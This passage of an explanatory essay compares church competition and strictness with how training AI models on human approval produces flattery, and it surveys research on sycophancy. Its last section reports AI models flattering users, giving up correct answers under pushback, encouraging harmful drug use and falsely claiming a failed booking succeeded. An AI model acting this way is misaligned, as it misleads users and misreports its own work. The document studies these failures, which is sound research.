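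The clothes contribute nothing to the services, yet the committed are better off by 0.5. This result depends on how much the rule burdens each group. If the burden on the half-hearted were only 0.5, they would stay, and the committed would have 0.9 instead of the 1.2 they had without the rule. If the rule drove out the half-hearted but its burden on the committed were more than 0.8, the committed would have been better off accepting the free riders.

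Some people give up more than others to follow the same rule. Someone with a good career and many friends outside the church has more to lose by dressing strangely. In McBride's summary of Iannaccone's theory, people with fewer secular opportunities tend to join the strict groups, which fits Smith's remark that austere sects recruited among the poor. Strict rules also change how members spend their time. A man whose church forbids him to go to the bar on Friday is more likely to come to choir practice, so a strict church can get more participation from the members it already has.

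The theory explains strict conduct without assuming that anyone likes strictness. This makes it difficult to test on real churches, whose members might like strictness because they believe God requires the rules or because they enjoy belonging to a group that stands out.

### Testing the theory without religion

Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013), in *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, tested the theory in a laboratory, with no religious doctrine involved. In the main sessions, 120 students played for money in groups of four. Each student had ten tokens and could keep them or put them into a group account. A token in the group account paid 0.40 experimental dollars to every member, or 1.60 in all. In the ordinary version of the game, a token paid 1.00 to a student who kept it. Everyone would earn more if all four contributed everything, but each student earned the most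 by keeping his own tokens.

The researchers then let the students choose how much to sacrifice. Each student picked a value, from 0.95 down to 0.55, for each token that members kept, and the researchers grouped students with similar choices. Nobody received the lost money. At 0.55, a selfish student would still keep every token, since a token in the group account returned only 0.40 to him, but contributing one now cost him 0.15 instead of 0.60.

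Students who wanted to cooperate were much more willing to accept the sacrifice. The researchers had asked each student how much they would contribute for each average amount the others might give, and classed those who would always give essentially nothing as free riders. About one free rider in six chose a group with more than the minimum sacrifice, while between 42 and 59 percent of the other types did. In the final round, members of the sacrifice groups contributed an average of 4.75 tokens, compared with 1.40 in the other groups. The team's summary, *Cooperation through unproductive costs* (2013), reports that contributions averaged about 85 percent in the most costly groups, 35 percent in the moderately costly ones and 15 percent in the least costly.

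The experiment shows that pointless costs can attract cooperative people without any shared belief or taste for hardship, but not that churches keep their rules for this reason. Earnings also rose much less than cooperation did. Students in costlier groups earned only slightly more on average, and in the first round of sacrifice the trend could have been due to chance.

A later experiment suggests that small sacrifices may pay better than large ones. Lang, Chvaja and colleagues (2022), in *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action*, had 372 Czech students choose between a group that gave up part of its money before every round and a group that did not. The sacrifice was 15 percent for some students and 2.5 percent for others. The larger sacrifice better separated cooperators from the rest, and those who made it contributed more of what they had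 left. But the students who made the small sacrifice earned the most. Rules that sort people well can still do more harm than good, as the dress code does in the invented congregation when its burden on the committed exceeds 0.8.

### Limits on strictness

Strict churches still have free riders, even though their demands are supposed to keep free riders out. McBride (2014), in *Why Churches Need Free-riders*, points out that nearly 8 million Jehovah's Witnesses preach from door to door each month, and a similar number of people attend their meetings without doing so. Mormon bishops send visitors to members they know contribute little. McBride argues that people come to value a religion by practising it, so a church has to support beginners for a while in the hope that they will contribute later. Strict rules then help it choose which beginners are worth supporting. On this account, even a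 strict church has a reason to make its first meetings pleasant, whatever it asks of people after they join.

The theory also does not easily explain churches that ask for very little. Makowsky (2010), in *A Theory of Liberal Churches*, sees this as a gap because the theory explains the success of strict groups so well. In the invented example, the half-hearted members who left could start their own church, but each would get only 0.4 from it.

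Carvalho (2015), in *Identity-Based Organizations*, asks why Episcopalian congregations do not become as demanding as Jehovah's Witnesses. His answer is that a church's doctrine limits how strict it can be. People in his model join a group to acquire an identity, such as that of a believer, and they acquire it mainly from one another. A member gains

τs − s²

minus whatever he dislikes about joining groups in general. Here s is the group's strictness, and τ, which Carvalho calls tension, is how much more the member values the group's identity than the mainstream one he would otherwise have. The first term is what he gets from being among committed people, and the second is the effort the group requires of him.

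Suppose τ is 0.8 for a sect that rejects much of what its neighbours believe. Its members gain most, 0.16, at a strictness of 0.4, and gain nothing at 0.8. If τ is only 0.4, because the doctrine is close to what most people think, members gain most, 0.04, at a strictness of 0.2, and gain nothing at 0.4. The strictness that is best for the sect would therefore empty the more conventional church. A group that demands nothing also fails, since its members take no part and have no identity to pass on. The model is too stark for mainstream groups, because it implies that nobody would join a group with conventional beliefs, when plenty of people do.

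Carvalho's result matters here because drift toward comfort concerns what is claimed to be true, and most of the other models concern what churches demand of their members. He shows how unusual beliefs can support heavy demands. His example of a belief far from the mainstream is creationism, which is also far from the evidence. Competition could therefore reward a church for moving away from the evidence without making its members' lives any easier.

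### When to expect comfort, strictness or both

The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what members want, what they can judge and whether they need each other.

| Model | Soft or comforting teaching | Strict teaching | Both side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBride | One church has protection from newcomers, and people are free to stay away | Most people want strictness, or nobody may stay away | Tastes vary and new churches can open |
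| Eswaran | Members cannot judge the message, and churches compete for them or need money | A church that values piety has secure members and income | Does not occur, because identical churches choose the same laxity |
| Iannaccone | Members gain little from one another's effort, or rules fail to deter free riders | Members depend on one another, and rules cost free riders much more than the committed | The committed separate from the half-hearted, who keep a laxer church |

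More than one row can apply to the same market. A church might use a dress code to keep out free riders and also tell its remaining members that a larger donation will make up for missed prayers. A single measure of strictness would miss this, because the church would be strict about clothes and lax about prayer. Iannaccone's reason for strictness no longer applies when people practise religion alone, or consult an assistant alone, since there are no free riders to keep out. McBride's reason still applies, because a person can want a severe teacher regardless of who else is being taught.

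The models also make different predictions about what happens when a country stops protecting an established church. McBride would expect most of the new churches to be stricter than the old one, which had been growing more lenient to attract people who might otherwise stay at home. Eswaran would expect people to spend more time on religion at first, as they found churches that suited them, but less if churches kept opening, because each would ask for less prayer and more money. If Iannaccone is right, the new churches that grow should be those whose rules put off half-hearted members, and their members should give both more time and more money.

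## What churches taught when they competed: the evidence

The ideal test of these models would compare several decades of sermons from towns where churches gained rivals with sermons from towns where they did not. Such records are scarce because few preachers kept every sermon. Researchers have had to use better-preserved evidence, such as attendance figures, advertising, court records and, more recently, the sermons that churches post online.

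### Counting churches and counting worshippers

For years, the usual evidence was attendance. If competition makes churches work harder to please people, more people should go to church where they have more choice. Researchers measured choice with a pluralism index. They squared each church's share of all churchgoers, added the squares and subtracted the total from 1. The index is 0 where all churchgoers attend the same church, and 0.5 where two churches split them equally.

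Mark Chaves and Philip Gorski (2001) reviewed the published tests in *Religious Pluralism and Religious Participation* (McBride's later paper has the same title) and found that participation did not generally rise with pluralism. David Voas, Daniel Olson and Alasdair Crockett (2002) then showed in *Religious Pluralism and Participation* that most of the earlier results, positive or negative, meant very little because the pluralism index and the attendance rate are calculated from the same figures.

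An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose choice has no effect on whether anyone goes to church, and four counties have different numbers of Catholics and Protestants for historical reasons.

| County | Catholic churchgoers (% of population) | Protestant churchgoers (% of population) | Total attendance (%) | Pluralism index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0.32 |
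| C | 40 | 5 | 45 | 0.20 |
| D | 40 | 30 | 70 | 0.49 |

A researcher who compared A with B would conclude that pluralism keeps people away from church, while one who compared C with D would conclude that it brings them in. The results differ only because the number of Catholics, the larger group, varies between A and B, while the number of Protestants, the smaller group, varies between C and D. Voas and his colleagues showed that this method cannot reveal an effect of competition on attendance, not that no effect exists. A sound test needs a measure of competition that is not calculated from attendance.

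When Communism ended, governments in 16 countries stopped suppressing churches at about the same time. Barro, Dewitte and Iannaccone (2025), in *Looking Backward*, estimated attendance in 66 countries, in some cases as far back as the 1920s. They used surveys from 1991 to 2018 in which about 200,000 people said how often they had gone to services as children and how often their parents had gone at that time. An 80-year-old surveyed in 1991, for example, gave information about 1923. Memories can be wrong, but the national figures closely match those from surveys taken at the time, where these exist (correlation 0.93).

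Freedom to compete is evidently not enough by itself to raise church attendance. In the formerly Communist countries, adult attendance rose by perhaps three percentage points relative to other countries by 2000, but the gain had disappeared by 2005. Orthodox countries were an exception, with a lasting rise of about ten points. Barro and colleagues suggest that decades without religious practice may have left churches with few people to mobilise. In Poland, by contrast, the Catholic Church had been the centre of opposition to the regime, and attendance fell once it lost that role.

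### The decline of preaching on hell

Attendance figures are also weak evidence of what preachers say. The best-known claim about sermon content is that American churches stopped preaching about hell because it put people off.

In 1986 the church historian Martin Marty called the passing of hell from modern consciousness a major trend that was still "largely undocumented", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thinks It's a Good Trend*. He said that Catholics and Protestants had not repealed the doctrine but were "ceasing to make much of" it. He later blamed market research for leading popular evangelists to drop the subject. Fred Johns, a pastor in Alabama, describes a similar pressure in the Baptist Standard's *Hell no most pastors insist when it comes to sermon topics*, saying that preachers avoid the topic of damnation "out of fear we'll not appear relevant".

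The decline in preaching about hell began too early for market research to have started it. A columnist in Christianity Today's *Review of Current Religious Thought* (1958) had little doubt that the traditional churches had changed their preaching, though not their creeds. He recalled an article about a "No-hell Church" where nobody had mentioned the doctrine for more than 20 years. A writer quoted in Beliefnet's *What do you think?* dates the change among liberal Protestants to the nineteenth century. Evangelicals seem to have followed much later. O'Gieblyn, in *How do you sell God in the 21st century?*, remembers growing up as an evangelical terrified of hell, and sees pastors abandoning it only in recent years. Market research might help explain this later change among evangelicals.

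Preachers do not seem to have been responding to a decline in their listeners' belief in hell either. In a 1952 poll that Marty cited, 42 percent of Americans did not believe in hell, so at most 58 percent did. Beliefnet gives a later, undated figure of 59 percent. The two surveys may have asked different questions, but they show no collapse in belief.

But people can believe in hell without expecting to go there. When the magazine U.S. Catholic polled its readers in 1983, only 1 percent imagined they might go to hell, and only 22 percent were ready to picture Hitler there. Marty noticed that the television evangelist Jimmy Swaggart still preached about hell, but reserved it for secular humanists and Soviet communists, "not for the nice people in the congregation". Such a sermon can flatter its listeners, much as the preachers Hume described pleased theirs by abusing rival sects. To measure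 drift toward comfort, researchers would therefore need to know who preachers think is going to hell, as well as how often they mention it.

The best recent evidence on what preachers say comes from the Pew Research Center, which collected 49,719 sermons that 6,431 churches had posted online between April 7 and June 1, 2019. Phrases such as "eternal hell" and "eternity in hell" were about three times as common in evangelical churches as in others. But someone who listened to every sermon an evangelical church posted in those eight weeks had about a one-in-ten chance of hearing such a phrase, and a 99 percent chance of hearing the word "love". Most evangelicals still believe in hell. U.S. Catholic's *Has hell frozen over* reports that 82 percent of people in evangelical churches do, compared with 56 percent of mainline Protestants, who belong to older and generally more liberal denominations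 such as the Methodists and Presbyterians.

Pew's figures are consistent with preachers leaving out an unpleasant doctrine that most of their listeners accept. But they cannot show a decline, because they cover a single period. That period included Easter, when sermons may be unusual, and the churches were larger and more urban than average. A preacher could also have warned of hell at length without using any of the phrases Pew counted.

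The evidence that competition caused the decline is thin. None of these sources compares churches that had many rivals with churches that had few. According to Ligonier Ministries (2014), an evangelical organisation that deplores the trend, Marty's research consisted of searching the leading theological journals for articles on hell. He found none from the previous century. That suggests theologians had lost interest in hell too, and since they didn't need to attract congregations, something other than competition was probably at work. Mike Wittmer, a theologian quoted by Crosswalk, proposes that many Christians now live next door to good people of other faiths and so find it harder to believe that God would send their neighbours to hell. If so, churches could have softened their teaching even without new competitors.

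### Helping members the church had neglected

Mexico provides better evidence of a response to rivals, although the evidence is more about what clergy did for people than what they taught. In *Religious Competition and Ethnic Mobilization in Latin America*, Trejo (2009) argues that Catholic clergy who had long ignored poor indigenous parishioners became important supporters of indigenous movements because Protestants had begun to recruit in the countryside.

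Protestant converts were getting social services, local control of their churches and worship in their own language. Catholic parishioners, who could now join the Protestants instead, demanded the same. The Catholic clergy could not decentralise their church's hierarchy, and few villagers had reason to trust them because the Church had sided with the rich for centuries. The clergy therefore tried to keep their members by taking up indigenous causes outside the church.

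Trejo supports this argument with his own data on indigenous mobilisation in Mexico, along with life histories and case studies. He rejects the main rival explanation, that the clergy were acting on new ideas from the Second Vatican Council, the 1960s meeting of Catholic bishops. The council addressed the whole Church, so it alone cannot explain why clergy would be more active where Protestants recruited more. But Protestants may have done best in villages where people were already discontented and ready to organise. If so, the same discontent could have produced both the conversions and the protests.

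If Trejo is right, competition made the Church more useful to people it had neglected, which is hardly a drift toward comfort. The villagers wanted practical things, and they could see whether a priest spoke their language or turned up to support them. A church can also please people by supporting their protest movement without telling them anything false.

### Fear as a selling point

Competition may also have led churches to frighten people. In the Middle Ages, the Church generally refused to prosecute witches, though many people believed in them and wanted trials. In 1258 Pope Alexander IV issued a canon to prevent prosecutions. But between about 1520 and 1700, European authorities tried at least 80,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

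*Witch Trials* (Leeson and Russ, 2017) attributes the witch trials to competition between Catholics and Protestants. The Catholic Church could persecute its rivals in Spain and Italy, where nearly everyone was loyal to it, but not in much of Germany, where many rulers and their subjects had become Protestants. There, each side had to show people that it could protect them from the devil, and a public trial was an effective way to do so. Executions drew hundreds and sometimes thousands of spectators, and clergy often preached about witchcraft beforehand. In 1628 the Protestants of Wertheim asked their count to prosecute more witches because Catholic Bamberg and Würzburg were already doing it.

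To test the theory, Leeson and Russ compiled records of 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850. They had no figures for how many Catholics and Protestants lived in each place, so they measured competition by the locations and dates of 424 battles in Europe's wars of religion. From 1500 to 1699, each additional battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8 percent more people tried.

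Some countries might have had more battles and more trials for unrelated reasons. When Leeson and Russ allowed for lasting differences between countries, and for changes over time that affected all of them, the figure fell to 3 percent. If competition was causing the trials, later battles should not predict earlier trials. Leeson and Russ checked this too, and found no clear relationship between trials in one decade and battles in the next two.

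The best-known rival explanation is that cold years ruined harvests and people blamed witches, who they believed could control the weather. Leeson and Russ found that a typical increase in the number of battles went with 27 to 46 percent more people on trial, while a typical drop in temperature went with 8 to 16 percent more, which could be chance. They admit that historical weather records are poor. They also found little support for explanations based on income or the strength of the state. In Scotland, however, Christian's *The Political and Economic Role of Elites in Persecution* found more trials when the weather was good for crops and when taxable exports fetched higher prices. He argues that trials were expensive and that local elites held more of them when they had the money. Competition between churches and the wealth of local elites could both have played a part, since elites needed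 a motive to hold trials as well as the money.

Battles are also an imperfect measure of competition for members. Switzerland, with about a million people, had only 4 battles but tried 9,796 people for witchcraft, while the Netherlands had 54 battles and tried 369. War frightens people and disrupts government whether or not churches are seeking converts. After 1555, princes in the Holy Roman Empire chose the religion of their territories, so a villager who admired a Protestant witch trial could not necessarily become a Protestant, though the clergy might still have wanted his loyalty.

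The Church changed its official position on witchcraft before it faced Protestant competition. Theologians in Paris declared witchcraft real in 1398, and a papal bull authorised violence against witches in 1484, a generation before Luther's protest. Competition can therefore explain why authorities acted on the doctrine so often, but not where it came from. The trials also reassured people as well as frightening them, because churches used them to teach that the devil was at work in the village and that the church could defeat him. A church can offer more reassurance by first exaggerating the danger, and both the warning and the reassurance can be false.

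### Different sermons for different people

Berger expected competition to make churches more alike, while in McBride's location model they spread out to serve different tastes. Churches do seem to differ in what they preach, even within a denomination. *Natural Language Analyses Reveal Religious Niches in 24,479 American Sermons* compares transcripts by computer from 4,925 Christian churches in six denominations and 1,358 counties. It measures the sermons' themes, emotional tone and moral and personal values, then estimates how much of the variation lies between counties, denominations and individual churches.

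Most of the variation was between individual churches, for example in how often their preachers expressed excited, positive emotions and how much they appealed to traditional morality. Denominations differed less, mainly in how liberal or conservative their values were and how much they talked about ritual. Counties hardly differed at all. Someone looking for an upbeat sermon might therefore find one without leaving their denomination or county.

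The researchers interpret these differences as niches in a religious market. That is plausible, but preachers also have different personalities, so their sermons would differ even if they never thought about attracting anyone. With about five transcripts per church, it is hard to tell a church's strategy from its preacher's habits. A stronger test would be whether sermons vary more between churches in counties where churches have more rivals nearby. The small differences between counties can't show this, because sermons in two counties can be similar on average but vary by very different amounts within each county.

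Churches seem to respond to particular neighbours. Homan (2024), in *Understanding Competition in Social Space*, traced the histories of religious congregations in Manhattan from 1949 to 1999. He points out that many earlier tests of the market theory either did not specify which groups were supposed to be competing or ignored competition between individual congregations. For example, a Baptist church may worry about another Baptist church two streets away but not about a nearby synagogue.

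Homan found that congregations became more likely to advertise when the number of theologically similar congregations nearby increased, and less likely to when the number of dissimilar ones increased. He followed the same congregations over time, so he could rule out that some had always advertised more than others. But the neighbourhoods were also changing. If many Baptists moved into an area, new Baptist churches might open there, and an existing one might advertise to reach the newcomers even if it wasn't worried about the new churches. Homan's results also concern advertising, not doctrine, and a congregation can advertise more without changing what it teaches.

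### When a church relaxes its demands

The largest study of a church that became less strict is about Vatican II, which met from 1962 to 1965. The reforms let priests say Mass in local languages instead of Latin, recognised Protestant denominations as churches and ended requirements such as eating fish on Fridays. The study offers evidence on how people respond when a church relaxes its rules. It is not good evidence that competition makes churches relax them, because the council surprised most observers and did not follow a crisis that demanded reform.

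Barro and colleagues compared countries where at least half the population had been Catholic in 1900 with the other countries in their sample. Before the Second Vatican Council, attendance in the two groups followed similar paths. From 1965 to 2015, it fell by about four percentage points per decade in the Catholic countries relative to the others. They allowed for differences in schooling, infant mortality and economic growth, and found a similar decline when they compared Catholic countries only with Protestant and Orthodox ones. Barro told the Harvard Gazette that the relative fall added up to about 20 points (*Data bolsters theory about plunging Catholic Mass attendance*).

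The results fit Iannaccone's theory of strict churches. If demanding rules keep half-hearted members out, relaxing those rules should make participation less rewarding for everyone else. The economist Rachel McCleary, who is married to Barro, gives a different explanation in Catholic News Agency (2025). She thinks the reforms made the Church more secular when people wanted something different from the world around them, and compares this to "losing your brand". This could cause a church to lose members even if it had no free riders.

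Barro warned that the study "cannot exclude the possibility" that something else happened at the same time. The most important candidate is the dispute over contraception. During the council, many Catholics came to expect the Church to permit it, and a papal commission recommended a more liberal position, but Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the ban in 1968. Among American Catholics, weekly attendance fell from 68 percent in 1966 to 52 percent in 1978, then stayed level until at least 1984. Michael Hout and Andrew Greeley, who reported those figures in 1987, blamed the 1968 ruling in particular. Sexual abuse scandals probably added to the decline later.

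These explanations imply opposite things about whether people want comfort. If Iannaccone is right, Catholics stopped attending because their Church had become too lenient. If Hout and Greeley are right, many stopped because it kept a rule they disliked. Barro and his colleagues grouped the attendance data into five-year periods, so they cannot easily separate the effects of a council that ended in 1965 from those of a ruling in 1968. The decline suggests that relaxing some demands is not enough to keep people in church, but it does not show that keeping every demand would have worked.

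The same data allow a rough test of Williams's idea that people seek reassurance when events threaten what they believe. Barro and colleagues estimate that attendance rises by 1.1 percentage points after a major war and by 0.5 points after an economic depression. Both effects are small, and the depression effect for adults is no longer statistically clear once the researchers allow for changes common to all countries. Higher attendance also does not show that people came for comforting doctrine, because churches give practical help in hard times. A man who loses his job may go to church for a meal or to hear about work.

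### Growth through births

American Protestantism seems at first to provide stronger evidence that people prefer strict churches. Mainline denominations had over 60 percent of Protestants in the 1950s but about 40 percent in the 1990s, while conservative ones such as the Southern Baptists and Pentecostals grew. According to Christianity Today's *Tell Me Again* (2004), Dean Kelley set the terms of the debate in the 1970s by arguing that conservative churches were growing despite their strict demands and seemingly outdated theology, and that sectarian groups were best at attracting new members.

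Hout, Greeley and Wilde (2001), in *The Demographic Imperative in Religious Change in the United States*, found a simpler explanation for most of the change. Conservative women had more children and had them earlier. Among women born early in the twentieth century, the difference was nearly one child per woman. Such differences compound over generations. In an invented example, two denominations start with equal numbers of women, and every child stays in the mother's church. If women in one have three children each and women in the other have two, the first denomination will have 60 percent of the children in the next generation and 69 percent in the one after.

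Hout and colleagues used national surveys from 1974 to 1998 that recorded people's current denomination, the one they grew up in and how many children they had. They simulated Protestants born between 1900 and 1973, isolating one cause of change at a time. Differences in births explained 76 percent of the shift toward conservative denominations. Switching from mainline to conservative churches explained none of it, because the rate of switching had not increased. Most of the remaining shift occurred because fewer conservatives moved to mainline churches. Religion Watch's *Researchers putting the sex in secularization* reports that the political scientist George Hawley later reached a similar conclusion, giving high fertility more weight than strict beliefs in most cases.

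Teaching could still have affected membership indirectly. Mainline clergy helped to promote family planning while conservative Protestants opposed it, so doctrine may have affected how many children people had. Strict churches may also have become better at keeping the children who grew up in them. But growth that comes mainly from births is not evidence that a denomination's teaching attracts outsiders. Membership counts can therefore be a misleading measure of what people want to hear, especially over several generations.

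### How often competition leads to comfort

The evidence that competition changes what churches do is much stronger than the evidence that it changes their doctrine. Competition probably led Catholic clergy in Mexico to support indigenous causes and congregations in Manhattan to advertise more. It may also have increased the number of witch trials, although that finding depends on using battles to measure competition. The clearest move toward comfort in these studies is the fading of hell from church teaching, but nobody has shown that competition caused it. Researchers have not measured how often competition makes teaching more comforting, so these studies do not show that it usually does.

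The historical evidence does not rule out a slow drift toward comfort either. Historians can count trials and congregations from old records, but small changes in ordinary sermons are much harder to recover. Online sermons now make a better test possible. Researchers could collect them from the same churches every few years and check whether preachers become more reassuring after similar churches open nearby, compared with preachers who gain no new rivals. They would also need to record when a preacher leaves, because a new preacher could change the sermons even if the competition stayed the same.

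## How training on human approval produces flattery

AI training leaves good records. Developers keep the ratings they use, and a few publish copies of a model from each stage of its training, so researchers can measure flattery before and after each stage. The training procedure is also simple enough to write as a formula, which shows how a slight preference for flattery among raters can become a strong habit in an assistant.

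### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Suppose raters compare two replies to the man with the food truck, one agreeing that his budget is sound and one correcting it. The reward model gives each reply a score, or reward, and developers usually fit these scores to the raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

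Here r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Equal rewards give each answer a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a larger gap makes the choice more predictable. If raters pick the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time, the fitted gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

When the developers train the assistant on these rewards, they also penalise it for moving far from its starting behaviour. They need the penalty because the reward model is a poor guide to answers unlike those the raters saw. A number β sets the size of the penalty. If training works perfectly, the final probability of an answer y is

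p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where p₀(y) is its probability before this training and Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β means a weaker penalty, so rewards count for more.

Suppose that before training, the assistant was equally likely to agree with the man or correct him. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.2 in favor of agreeing makes the assistant exp(0.2/0.1) ≈ 7.4 times as likely to agree as to correct him, so it agrees 88 percent of the time after training. At β = 0.05, the factor is about 55, and it agrees 98 percent of the time.

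| Raters choosing the agreeing answer | Trained assistant agrees, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 12% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 83% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |

At β = 1, the assistant agrees exactly as often as raters chose agreement. As the penalty weakens, it gives the more popular answer increasingly often, much as a party with 55 percent of the vote in every district wins every seat. The first row shows that a slight dislike of agreement grows in the same way. If raters liked severity, as Smith's workmen did, the same training would produce a severe assistant.

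The result also depends on how often the assistant agreed at first. With the same raters and β = 0.1, an assistant that started out agreeing only 1 percent of the time would end up agreeing 7 percent of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this mechanism in general in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference optimization with a reward model. Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) They point out that a model already confident of the right answer, whatever the user thinks, has little room to drift.

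They also show that average rewards can mislead when many answers are possible. In an invented example, every correcting answer earns 0.1, while 99 in 100 agreeing answers earn nothing and the hundredth, which is unusually charming, earns 1. Agreeing answers earn less on average, and at β = 1 training slightly reduces agreement, from 50 to 48 percent. At β = 0.1 training raises agreement to 99 percent, and nearly all of the agreeing answers are the charming one.

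Real training falls short of this ideal because reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and developers have limited computing power. The table is therefore a better guide to the direction of the pressure than to its size.

### What raters and reward models prefer

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence that human ratings favour agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from ratings published by the AI company Anthropic, used a language model to label them for 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy, and tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. In the formula, however, a difference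 of a few points can be enough to produce flattery.

The same researchers also collected 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The test was demanding because each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored the endorsement above a correction without an explanation 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 percent of the time. Human raters also tended to choose the explained corrections, though less reliably for harder misconceptions.

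These raters did not hold the misconceptions, so the endorsements did not flatter them. They also had no internet access, and many probably could not tell which answer was right. This fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, in which readers who want only the truth still reward newspapers for plausible mistakes.

More recent work suggests that reward models score agreement higher on some questions and correction higher on others. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies earned a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of replies, agreement became more common on the questions where it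 had earned the higher average reward and less common on the rest, as their theory predicts.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) measured how agreeable the answers raters preferred were in three sets of human ratings. In Anthropic's set, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5 percent of comparisons, less agreeable in 24.9 percent, and tied in the rest. If ties count as half, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 55 percent of the time, the same figure as in the worked example. In a newer set, with raters from five countries, the two shares were almost equal.

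Much of this agreement was deserved because the user was right. Mistaken claims are a better test, and the datasets differ on them. When users made mistaken moral claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while the raters from five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Raters' preference for agreement may therefore depend on who they are and what researchers ask them to judge.

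Bhattacharjee and colleagues think their results weaken the simple account that human ratings teach models to flatter. Their conclusion fairly describes the ratings, but they did not train a model on them. A model could learn from many cases of deserved agreement that agreeing is generally rewarded, and the formula shows how a 55 percent preference could then grow.

### Which stage of training is responsible

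After pretraining a model on a large body of text, and before preference optimization, developers usually fine-tune it on examples of requests with good answers. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reward-based training began, and that some forms of sycophancy became more common during that training. But when they used the reward model from that training to pick the best of several answers from an earlier model, two forms became rarer.

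*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest case against blaming preference optimization for sycophancy. The study tested three small open models at every stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After fine-tuning on examples, every model already scored at least 92 percent as high as it would after preference optimization. Preference optimization raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a test of social flattery, such as validating people who were in the wrong, one model's score rose from 41 percent after pretraining to 77 percent after fine-tuning, then fell slightly after preference optimization. The sets of examples that most strongly activated the models' internal pattern for sycophancy tended to contain words such as "pleased" and "glad".

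These results do not rule out human approval as an earlier cause. AI models that had themselves undergone preference optimization wrote many of the examples, so a preference for agreement could have passed from human raters to one model and then to the next. AI systems rather than people also supplied most or all of the comparisons for at least two of the three models. The study is therefore a better test of preference optimization as a technique than of the effects of human ratings.

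Studies disagree partly because sycophancy covers at least two behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. In one test, the question came with a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Every model moved toward the claim straight after pretraining, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. Models may well learn this from ordinary text, since experts are often right.

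In the other test, the model answered correctly and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The pretrained models mostly kept their answers. The finished models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6 and 52 percent of their most firmly held ones. Later training is therefore the likelier cause of this behaviour, though the cause is not always preference optimization. In the Tülu 3 family, the behaviour was worst after training on examples, and preference optimization reduced it. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that pretrained models gave way to misleading hints much less than finished ones.

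In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that preference optimization of another model, OLMo 3, raised the share of correct answers the model dropped under pushback from 12 to 32 percent. Yet the training data contained no obvious flattery. Only 11 of about 260,000 comparisons involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed undue agreement.

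The likely explanation is that nearly half the comparisons paired an answer from a large model with one from a small model and always marked the large model's answer as better. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give way under pushback. When the researchers trained on these pairs with the labels swapped, the rate fell to 0.6 percent. The assistant had apparently picked up the large model's tendency to give way from answers that showed no sign of it. A company could therefore end up with a flattering assistant even if nobody had rewarded a flattering answer.

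Yang and colleagues studied the same stage of the same model and found increases of only two to four points on their tests. How much of sycophancy comes from preference optimization depends heavily on the test as well as the training data, so no single percentage can describe it.

### Training on users' reactions

Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, but a company can also train a model on the reactions of the people who asked. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that this produces more sycophancy, because someone who believes a false claim will favour answers that support it.

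Meta has tried training on real users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users gave to about one message in a thousand. They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave most weight to hearts received 28 percent more of them than the ordinary version. Its tone became more positive, but it scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Too much weight on hearts could also lead a model to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

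Hearts and a bubbly tone do not show that the assistant told users anything false. The timing of people's reactions, however, can teach a model to flatter. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving commercial chatbots, reports that people tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. The developers decided against training directly on these clicks, partly because they saw the same problem in ChatGPT. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, withdrew a flattering update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

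Training on approval can also teach a model to treat some users worse than others. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a therapy chatbot learned to encourage users who said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, because those users approved of encouragement. In another, a booking assistant learned to tell users that it had made a booking when its software had failed.

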